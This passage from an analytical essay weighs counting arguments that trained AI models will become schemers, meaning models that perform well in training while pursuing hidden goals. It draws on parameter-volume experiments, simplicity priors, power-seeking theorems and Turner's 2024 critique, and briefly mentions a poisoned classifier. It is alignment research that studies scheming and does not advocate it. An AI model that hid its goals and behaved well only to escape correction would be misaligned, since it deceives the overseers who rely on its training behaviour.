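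| Measure | Straight line | Four curves together | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 1 | 4 | 4 to 1 for a curve |
| Number of parameter settings | 28 | 4 | 7 to 1 for the line |
| Programs, with the weight halved for each extra bit | 1/8 | 1/64 | 8 to 1 for the line |

The odds in the last row depend on the programming language, and are calculated for one in which the line takes 3 bits to write and each curve takes 8.

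The weights of real networks vary continuously, so one has to compare volumes instead of counting settings. If *a*, *b* and *c* can take any value between 0 and 1, and *d* and *e* stay at 0, the possible settings fill a cube. For an input of 2, about 42 per cent of the cube gives an answer within 0.1 of the line's. Only about 22 millionths of it gives an answer within 0.1 of the curve's, which is 4. If training picked a point in the cube at random, it would almost never find the curve, although the line and the curve fit the data equally well.

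Counting over parameters or programs therefore needn't predict overfitting. A network that memorised the answers to the 992 addition problems must store about 14,000 bits. A short program for addition needs far fewer, so it gets far more weight in the count, even though the memorising network could give any answers to other problems.

### What a schemer has to specify

A schemer doesn't have to memorise anything. As one commenter on Belrose and Pope's post pointed out, a capable model with almost any goal can do best by giving the right answers in training. It can do this with the same skill at addition as an honest model. This seems to be the best answer to the comparison with overfitting, because what makes memorising unlikely hardly applies to scheming. The same commenter accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons why models won't scheme with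 an understanding of their situation.

The commenter also regarded counting and simplicity as equivalent, reasoning that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and that any random bits that follow the shorter string can serve as the goal.

To see what this implies, suppose a network has *g* switches that determine its final goal and *s* switches for the extra machinery that scheming needs. A non-schemer needs all its goal switches in one particular arrangement, but nearly any arrangement of the other switches will do, as long as they don't happen to form working machinery for scheming. A schemer needs the machinery exactly right, but its goal switches can be in almost any arrangement. The ratio is then approximately

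$$\frac{\text{schemers}}{\text{non-schemers}}\approx\frac{2^{g}}{2^{s}}=2^{\,g-s}$$

If *g* is 20 and *s* is 12, schemers outnumber non-schemers by 256 to one. If *s* is 25, non-schemers outnumber schemers by 32 to one. Halving a program's weight for each bit it must specify gives the same ratios. The argument therefore depends on whether the right goal or the machinery for scheming takes more bits to specify, and nobody has measured either number in a real network.

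Carlsmith estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be, which bears on *g*. A trained model will already have concepts such as honesty and reward, so giving it a goal may only require pointing to one of them. If it has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer needs at most about 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save a schemer at most 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion, which Carlsmith considers a very small advantage. How much those 50 bits matter depends on how training selects solutions. They are a negligible share of the network's capacity, but if training favours solutions in proportion to their volume, fixing 50 bits makes a solution about 10¹⁵ times less likely.

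Another commenter asked what counting adds once goals are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter thought the simplest goals that fit the training should be favoured in the same way, and pointed out that language models often generalise as their developers hope, for example by following instructions in languages the instruction data didn't include. A defender replied that any count needs a measure, and that every measure he found reasonable gives most of the weight to goals other than the ones people want. This may be true, but he didn't calculate it for any measure, and the sign of *g* − *s* is what is in dispute.

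### Does training favour larger volumes?

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because solutions that generalise well take up much more of parameter space than solutions that don't. Gradient descent trains networks by making many small adjustments to the weights, each meant to reduce the error. If the hypothesis is right, picking weights at random until some setting fits the training data, which researchers call "guess and check", should produce networks that generalise about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

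Early results seemed to support this. Mingard and colleagues (2021) argued that gradient descent selects functions in roughly the proportions that random sampling would. Chiang and colleagues (2022) found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent on simple tasks. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, measured volumes for a small network that had to separate the points of a spiral. Among the parameter settings with no training errors, those in the largest volumes had very high test accuracy. But Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent, and attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set up the comparison. Peleg and Hein's experiments used at most 32 training examples, because guessing takes too long with more.

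Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a way to study larger training sets. They used small image classifiers whose weights could only be −1 or +1, with about 76,000 weights in the basic version. They ran a random walk through the possible settings, rather than guessing at random until a setting fit the training data, and made the walk progressively less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited. The strength of the correction needed to spread the visits evenly shows how many settings have each combination. From these counts they calculated the test accuracy of a typical network that fits all its training images. The table shows their results for the basic network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

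| Data | Training images | Typical network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Even without gradient descent, the typical network that fits 600 digit images classifies 75 per cent of new ones correctly, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing among the ten categories. This is strong evidence for counting parameter settings rather than functions. Gradient descent improves accuracy further, and in most comparisons its advantage shrinks with more data. But for a deeper network on the digits, the advantage rose from 8.3 percentage points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600.

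The shrinking gap may explain why Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets, found that typical networks often did as well as highly optimised ones. In one of their examples, however, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the shape of the network can matter. They studied a simplified model in which the network multiplies several matrices together to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements. As the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than picking weights without looking at the data, although gradient descent is known to do well. As it gets deeper, guess and check improves until it reconstructs the matrix perfectly. (The result about depth applies to a narrower class of networks.)

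These volumes are extremely small. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated that a random draw from its starting distribution would behave nearly the same as the trained model about once in 10 to the power of 360 million attempts, but they don't know how close this is to the true value. They also found that a poisoned image classifier occupied a smaller volume than a normal one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. They think real training is unlikely to sample networks exactly in proportion to volume, but find it reasonable that it does so roughly when choosing between separate regions of good solutions.

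Their figure for Pythia corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, compared with the 50 bits for naming a goal. If scheming made a network of this size do the rest of its work even one part in a million more or less compactly, the difference would be 1,200 bits. So even if training does favour large volumes, comparing the lengths of two goals is not enough to tell whether it favours scheming.

These experiments also measure how well networks do on new examples of a task, and a schemer could do as well as an honest model. The experiments help explain why networks don't overfit, but they don't show whether schemers take up more volume than non-schemers. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but they didn't test this.

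### Retargetability and scheming side by side

The post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) gives the general form of counting arguments. We draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also starts from a space with more of one kind of element than another, but it doesn't involve drawing from that space.

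| | Retargetability theorem | Counting argument for scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Things counted | parameter settings within each orbit | goals, or models with those goals |
| Weights | each member of an orbit counts once | equal, a matter of judgement, or based on volume or program length |
| Cases that training rules out | none, unless someone leaves them out of Θ | models that get a low reward |
| Link between good and bad cases | n permutations turn each setting that favours A into n that favour B | no permutation given |
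| Support for the inequality | a proof, if the conditions hold | an estimate |
| Missing step to a probability | a prior over settings | a measure over the models that training might produce |

One clear advantage of the scheming argument is that it considers only models that do well in training, so critics can't dismiss it just by saying that developers choose their rewards on purpose. Krakovna and Kramár's result about training-compatible goals combines the two approaches by using swaps but keeping only goals that fit the training.

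The lack of a permutation between honest models and schemers is a serious weakness in the counting argument. Swapping paperclips and staples only turns one schemer into another, which may be a reason to treat those two alike. Turning the coin collector into a schemer requires changing what it wants, making it care about the distant future, and adding the reasoning that leads it to behave well in the meantime. The symmetry that supports Turner and Tadepalli's proof for expected-utility rules doesn't apply to such a change.

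One can still pair each honest model with many schemers and use the n/k bound, since its derivation needs only pairings that don't overlap. Take Carlsmith's 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for each honest model, so that n is 2¹⁰⁰. Suppose it takes 100 bits to name one of their goals but only 20 to name the goal that the developers reward, perhaps because it comes up constantly in training. If the weight halves for each bit and the machinery for scheming takes *s* bits, each schemer is 2⁸⁰⁺ˢ times less likely than the honest model. Then

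$$\frac{n}{k}=\frac{2^{100}}{2^{80+s}}=2^{\,20-s}$$

This is the earlier ratio with *g* equal to 20. The enormous number of possible goals cancels out, as it did under the earlier prior that favours short descriptions. The ratio then depends only on how the penalty for specifying the rewarded goal compares with the penalty for scheming. The random-goals objection therefore applies to the strict counting argument in much the same way as to the theorem.

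### What Turner said in 2024

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, agreed with Belrose and Pope after reading a draft of their post. He wrote that the prominent counting arguments for scheming provide practically no evidence that pretraining and some further training on human feedback will make a model dangerous. In his view, these arguments count functions when they should estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, allowing for the many ways a network can implement the same behaviour. He thought this estimate would be much harder to make.

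Turner was sceptical of Hubinger's reply. By his account, Hubinger accepted that nobody understands parameter space well enough to make the count over parameters effective, so Turner didn't see how the original arguments could have rested on it. He considered a count over programs even less relevant than one over functions, which at least have something to do with neural networks. His dismissal of programs seems too harsh, because simple functions tend to occupy more of parameter space, so program length may be a rough guide to volume. But the answer depends on the difference between two unknown lengths, so a rough guide doesn't help much.

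In a footnote, Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers of them, and linked to the 2021 and 2022 power-seeking papers. He regretted spending thousands of hours on those theorems, which he blamed on the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek to maximise reward. In 2022 he had still thought that the second paper, unlike the first, might apply to realistic training. He doesn't explain the change in the footnote or identify any error in the proofs. Given the rest of the essay, he seems to reject the step from "most parameters" to what training will produce, which was never part of the proofs.

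Turner said he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy, and he excluded from his conclusion systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. Carlsmith's 25 per cent estimate is for goal-directed models trained on long real-world tasks, so the two are partly discussing different systems. Turner also thought that the probability of scheming drops substantially without the counting argument. That follows only for people whose estimate depended on the argument, as a good part of Carlsmith's did.

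He still worried that people would turn models into agents and give them large projects, that competition would push companies to automate decisions, and that states would misuse AI. He also supported testing models for scheming and thought it reasonable to have rules that require specific countermeasures if anyone observes a system seeking power on its own.
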